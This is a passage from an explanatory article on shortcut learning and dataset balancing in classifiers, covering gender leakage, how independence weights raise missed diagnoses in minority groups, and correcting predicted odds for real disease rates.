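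Methods that infer the shortcut from errors can also make a network rely less on one shortcut but more on another. On UrbanCars, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures after one pass through the data. After two passes, they matched the background less often and the object more often. Li and colleagues tried each version of the network as the first stage of Just Train Twice. With the one-pass network, the accuracy loss from an unusual background fell from 15.3 to 8.1 points, while the loss from an unusual object rose from 11.2 to 13.3. With the two-pass network, the background loss instead rose to 23.3 points and the object loss fell to 5.3.

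The best reply to this objection is to balance all the known shortcuts together and report accuracy for every combination. Subsampling is a poor way to do this because it leaves only 80 pictures for UrbanCars and halves the effect of the car itself. Group DRO, which kept all the pictures and used both shortcut labels, reached 75.2% accuracy when both shortcuts were unusual. Another method, which fits a separate classifier for each combination of shortcut values, reached at least 86.8% on all three kinds of unusual picture.

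Even these methods need some examples of each combination. If four independent shortcuts each match the label 95% of the time, only one picture in 160,000 would have all four mismatched, and Alavi's training set had 8,000 pictures. Group DRO reached 34.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 70.9% when he edited all four shortcuts in the pictures. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture and combined the layers' predictions, which gave at least 90.8% accuracy on every kind of unusual picture.

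Neither study settles how shortcuts interact in general. *MiMu* (2025), which examines several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the question to later research.

### Traces that nobody labelled

A balanced attribute can still influence predictions through things that go with it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, give the example of children in pictures of people cooking. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures for each combination of man or woman and cooking or not cooking, with children in the following numbers:

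| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 20 |
| Men | 30 | 10 |

Gender doesn't predict cooking here, but 90 of the 120 pictures with children show cooking. A network that relies on children to detect cooking would label 80 women but only 40 men as cooking, although 100 of each are. Balancing by gender can't prevent this, because children predict cooking among both men and women.

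Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens on COCO, where the network names the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where it names the action. They subsampled each dataset until every label appeared about equally often with men and women. Then they trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from either the true labels or the first network's output scores. They call the second classifier's accuracy "leakage", and random guessing would give 50%.

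| Training data | Gender from true labels | Gender from network's scores |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

After balancing, gender could hardly be predicted from the labels, but it could still be predicted from the networks' scores. Wang and colleagues also compared each network with a hypothetical one that makes the same number of mistakes at random. The excess leakage over this baseline was slightly higher after balancing, rising from 9.9 to 10.4 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 21.6 on imSitu.

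These figures probably overstate the problem. The second classifier received the network's exact scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and exact scores can carry more information about the person. Wang and colleagues also say they evaluated all their networks on the original test split, where some labels still appear more often with one gender. If they measured leakage on those pictures, even a network that used no gender cue would reveal gender through its correct answers.

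Leakage also doesn't show that a network relies on gender. Men and women in the pictures may cook in different kitchens or hold different tools, and a network that scores those differences correctly will reveal gender even if it doesn't use gender to choose the label. Testing for reliance would require edited pictures, for instance with the children removed.

Wang and colleagues propose adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the main network's internal features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction fail. This lowered excess leakage by 53% to 67% and reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. It can remove traces of gender that nobody has listed, whereas balancing requires a label for each one. But it also removes information that the task may need, so developers should first check whether the attribute changes the true probability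 of the label.

### Missed cases move to another group

Independence weights make the label equally common in every group, even when its real frequency differs between groups. Ionescu and colleagues simulated how this affects patients. They generated 3,000 datasets for each of six conditions, and each dataset was a table of numbers describing 10,000 people. In one condition, 20% of the people belonged to a minority group with a disease rate of 13.5%, while everyone else had a rate of 10%.

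Without weights, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of the ill people in the minority, which was the group with the higher illness rate. With independence weights it missed 36.8%, or about 82 more people per 10,000 members of the group. When the group with the higher illness rate was the majority, its miss rate rose by 2.0 points instead of 6.1. The weights made the two groups' miss rates more equal, but when the group with the higher illness rate was the minority, about three quarters of the reduction in the gap came from missing more ill people in that group.

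Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. For every 10,000 people in the minority, the weighted model flagged about 154 fewer. About 82 of these were ill and 72 were healthy, so the new misses and avoided false alarms nearly cancelled out. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, although missing a disease may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The cause lies in the weights. Weighting changes the odds of disease for group $g$ in the training data, so the log-odds that a well-fitted model predicts for that group change by

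$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

where $\pi$ is the overall disease rate and $\pi_g$ the rate in the group. In the minority condition $\pi$ is 10.7%, so a group with a rate of 13.5% loses 0.26. With a threshold of 50%, the weighted model misses ill people whose true risk was between 50% and about 56%. A small group loses more because the overall rate is close to that of the larger group.

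Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with five other classifiers, including a small neural network. In the minority with a higher disease rate, the share of ill people missed rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A decision tree had almost no gap between the groups before weighting, and weighting created a gap of 4.3 points. Weighting did help minorities with a lower disease rate, where the share of ill people missed by logistic regression fell by 11.2 points.

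The result also holds for images if the network can recognise the group from the pixels, because the formula doesn't depend on the kind of data. In the study by Zech and colleagues, networks recognised the hospital almost perfectly, and the pneumonia rates were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If half the training scans came from each, independence weights would lower the predicted log-odds of pneumonia by 0.88 for Mount Sinai patients and raise them by 2.87 for NIH patients. A Mount Sinai patient with a true risk of 70% would then fall just below the 50% threshold, and an NIH patient with a true risk of 5.4% would reach it.

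The size of the shift is harder to predict in a real image network. Ionescu and colleagues gave their classifiers the group as an input, but an image network may recognise the group only partly. The shift may then be smaller or affect the wrong patients. In a large network, it may also fade if the developers weight the training examples, but not if they subsample them.

Whether the shift does harm depends on how accurate the labels are. If doctors have screened one group less often, its recorded disease rate is too low, and raising its predicted risk may correct the error. Ionescu and colleagues give postpartum depression among minority women in the United States as a possible example. Where the recorded rates are accurate, they suggest setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise the share of missed cases, though they did not test this. Either way, developers should report missed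 cases and false alarms for every group before and after balancing.

### When the shortcut is real evidence

Balancing discards useful evidence when it removes a correlation that exists in the world, rather than one created by how people collected the pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the difference with birds. Waterbirds are more likely to appear against water, so balancing the backgrounds discards evidence, even if the developers have good reasons to do it. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts nothing about birds elsewhere, and balancing it discards no useful evidence.

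The loss matters most when the primary feature is hard to detect. With the Waterbirds training set's mix of birds and backgrounds, a network that can't detect the bird can still be right 95% of the time by using the background, but only 77% of the time without it.

Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues argue in *Contextual Reliability* (2023) that the same feature can mislead in one context and be essential in another. Their main example is a self-driving car that can see how fast a car in the next lane is going. If the other car slows down to turn, the self-driving car shouldn't copy it. At a pedestrian crossing, though, the same braking may be the only sign of a person hidden from view. Training the self-driving car always to copy the other car, or always to ignore it, would therefore be dangerous.

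Ghosal and colleagues propose a remedy with two stages. First, people mark which features matter in each example in a small part of the training data, and a model learns to predict this for new examples. A second model then learns to make the decision without being affected by the features the first marks as irrelevant. They report gains of about 6% over existing methods in image classification and 5% on recorded traffic. If the first model misjudges which features matter, the second will ignore the wrong ones, so the remedy depends on how well people can mark what matters.

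A patient's attribute can change the probability of disease without being visible in the diseased tissue, as sex does with breast cancer. In a hypothetical clinic for breast lumps, 20% of the women and 2% of the men have cancer. A certain appearance on the scan is four times as common in cancers as in harmless lumps, for both sexes.

When all four groups are equally common in the training data, half the women and half the men in it have cancer. A network trained on this data gives everyone whose scan has this appearance 4 to 1 odds of cancer, or a probability of 80%. The real odds for a woman are $4 \times 0.20/0.80 = 1$, a probability of 50%. For a man they are $4 \times 0.02/0.98 = 0.08$, or 7.5%, so the network greatly overestimates his risk even though it interprets the scan correctly.

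### Correcting for the real rates

Developers can repair this without changing the trained network. They multiply the predicted odds by the ratio of the real odds of disease in the patient's group to the odds in the balanced training data. This changes the odds from 4 to the correct values of 1 for the woman and 0.08 for the man. Kina and Petersen used the same formula in the opposite direction to remove the influence of chest drains. In Ionescu and colleagues' minority condition, the correction would add back the 0.26 in log-odds that the weights removed.

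The correction makes predictions depend on the attribute again, but developers can see and change this dependence. A clinic with different rates can enter its own numbers without retraining the network. The attribute also has little influence when the picture is clear. If a network trained on Waterbirds with equal groups is corrected for the original frequencies, the background again determines the answer for a badly blurred bird. But if the network gives a bird on land a 99.9% probability of being a waterbird, the corrected probability is still 94%.

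This works only under several assumptions:

- The group is known for each patient. Entering the wrong sex in the example would move the woman's risk from 50% to 7.5%.
- The real rates are known for the place where the network is in use. If the rate among women were 10% instead of 20%, her risk would be 31%.
- Cancers and harmless lumps look the same in use as in training, within each group. A new scanner or a clinic that sees earlier cancers could change this.
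- The network's probabilities are accurate on balanced data. If it is overconfident there, the corrected probabilities will be wrong too.
- Balancing has removed the network's own use of the rates. If the network had ignored the weights and already gave the woman 50%, the correction would count her sex twice and lower her risk to 20%.

Developers can check most of these by comparing the corrected probabilities with actual outcomes in each group, using recent images from the place where the classifier will be used. That comparison requires reliable diagnoses. If doctors find cancer less often in one group because they test that group less, the recorded rate will be too low, and the correction will reproduce the error that balancing might have reduced.

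A rate can also be accurate but unsuitable for the network's task. Collapsed lungs are more common among patients with a chest drain, but a network meant to find untreated cases shouldn't use that rate, because those patients don't have a drain yet.
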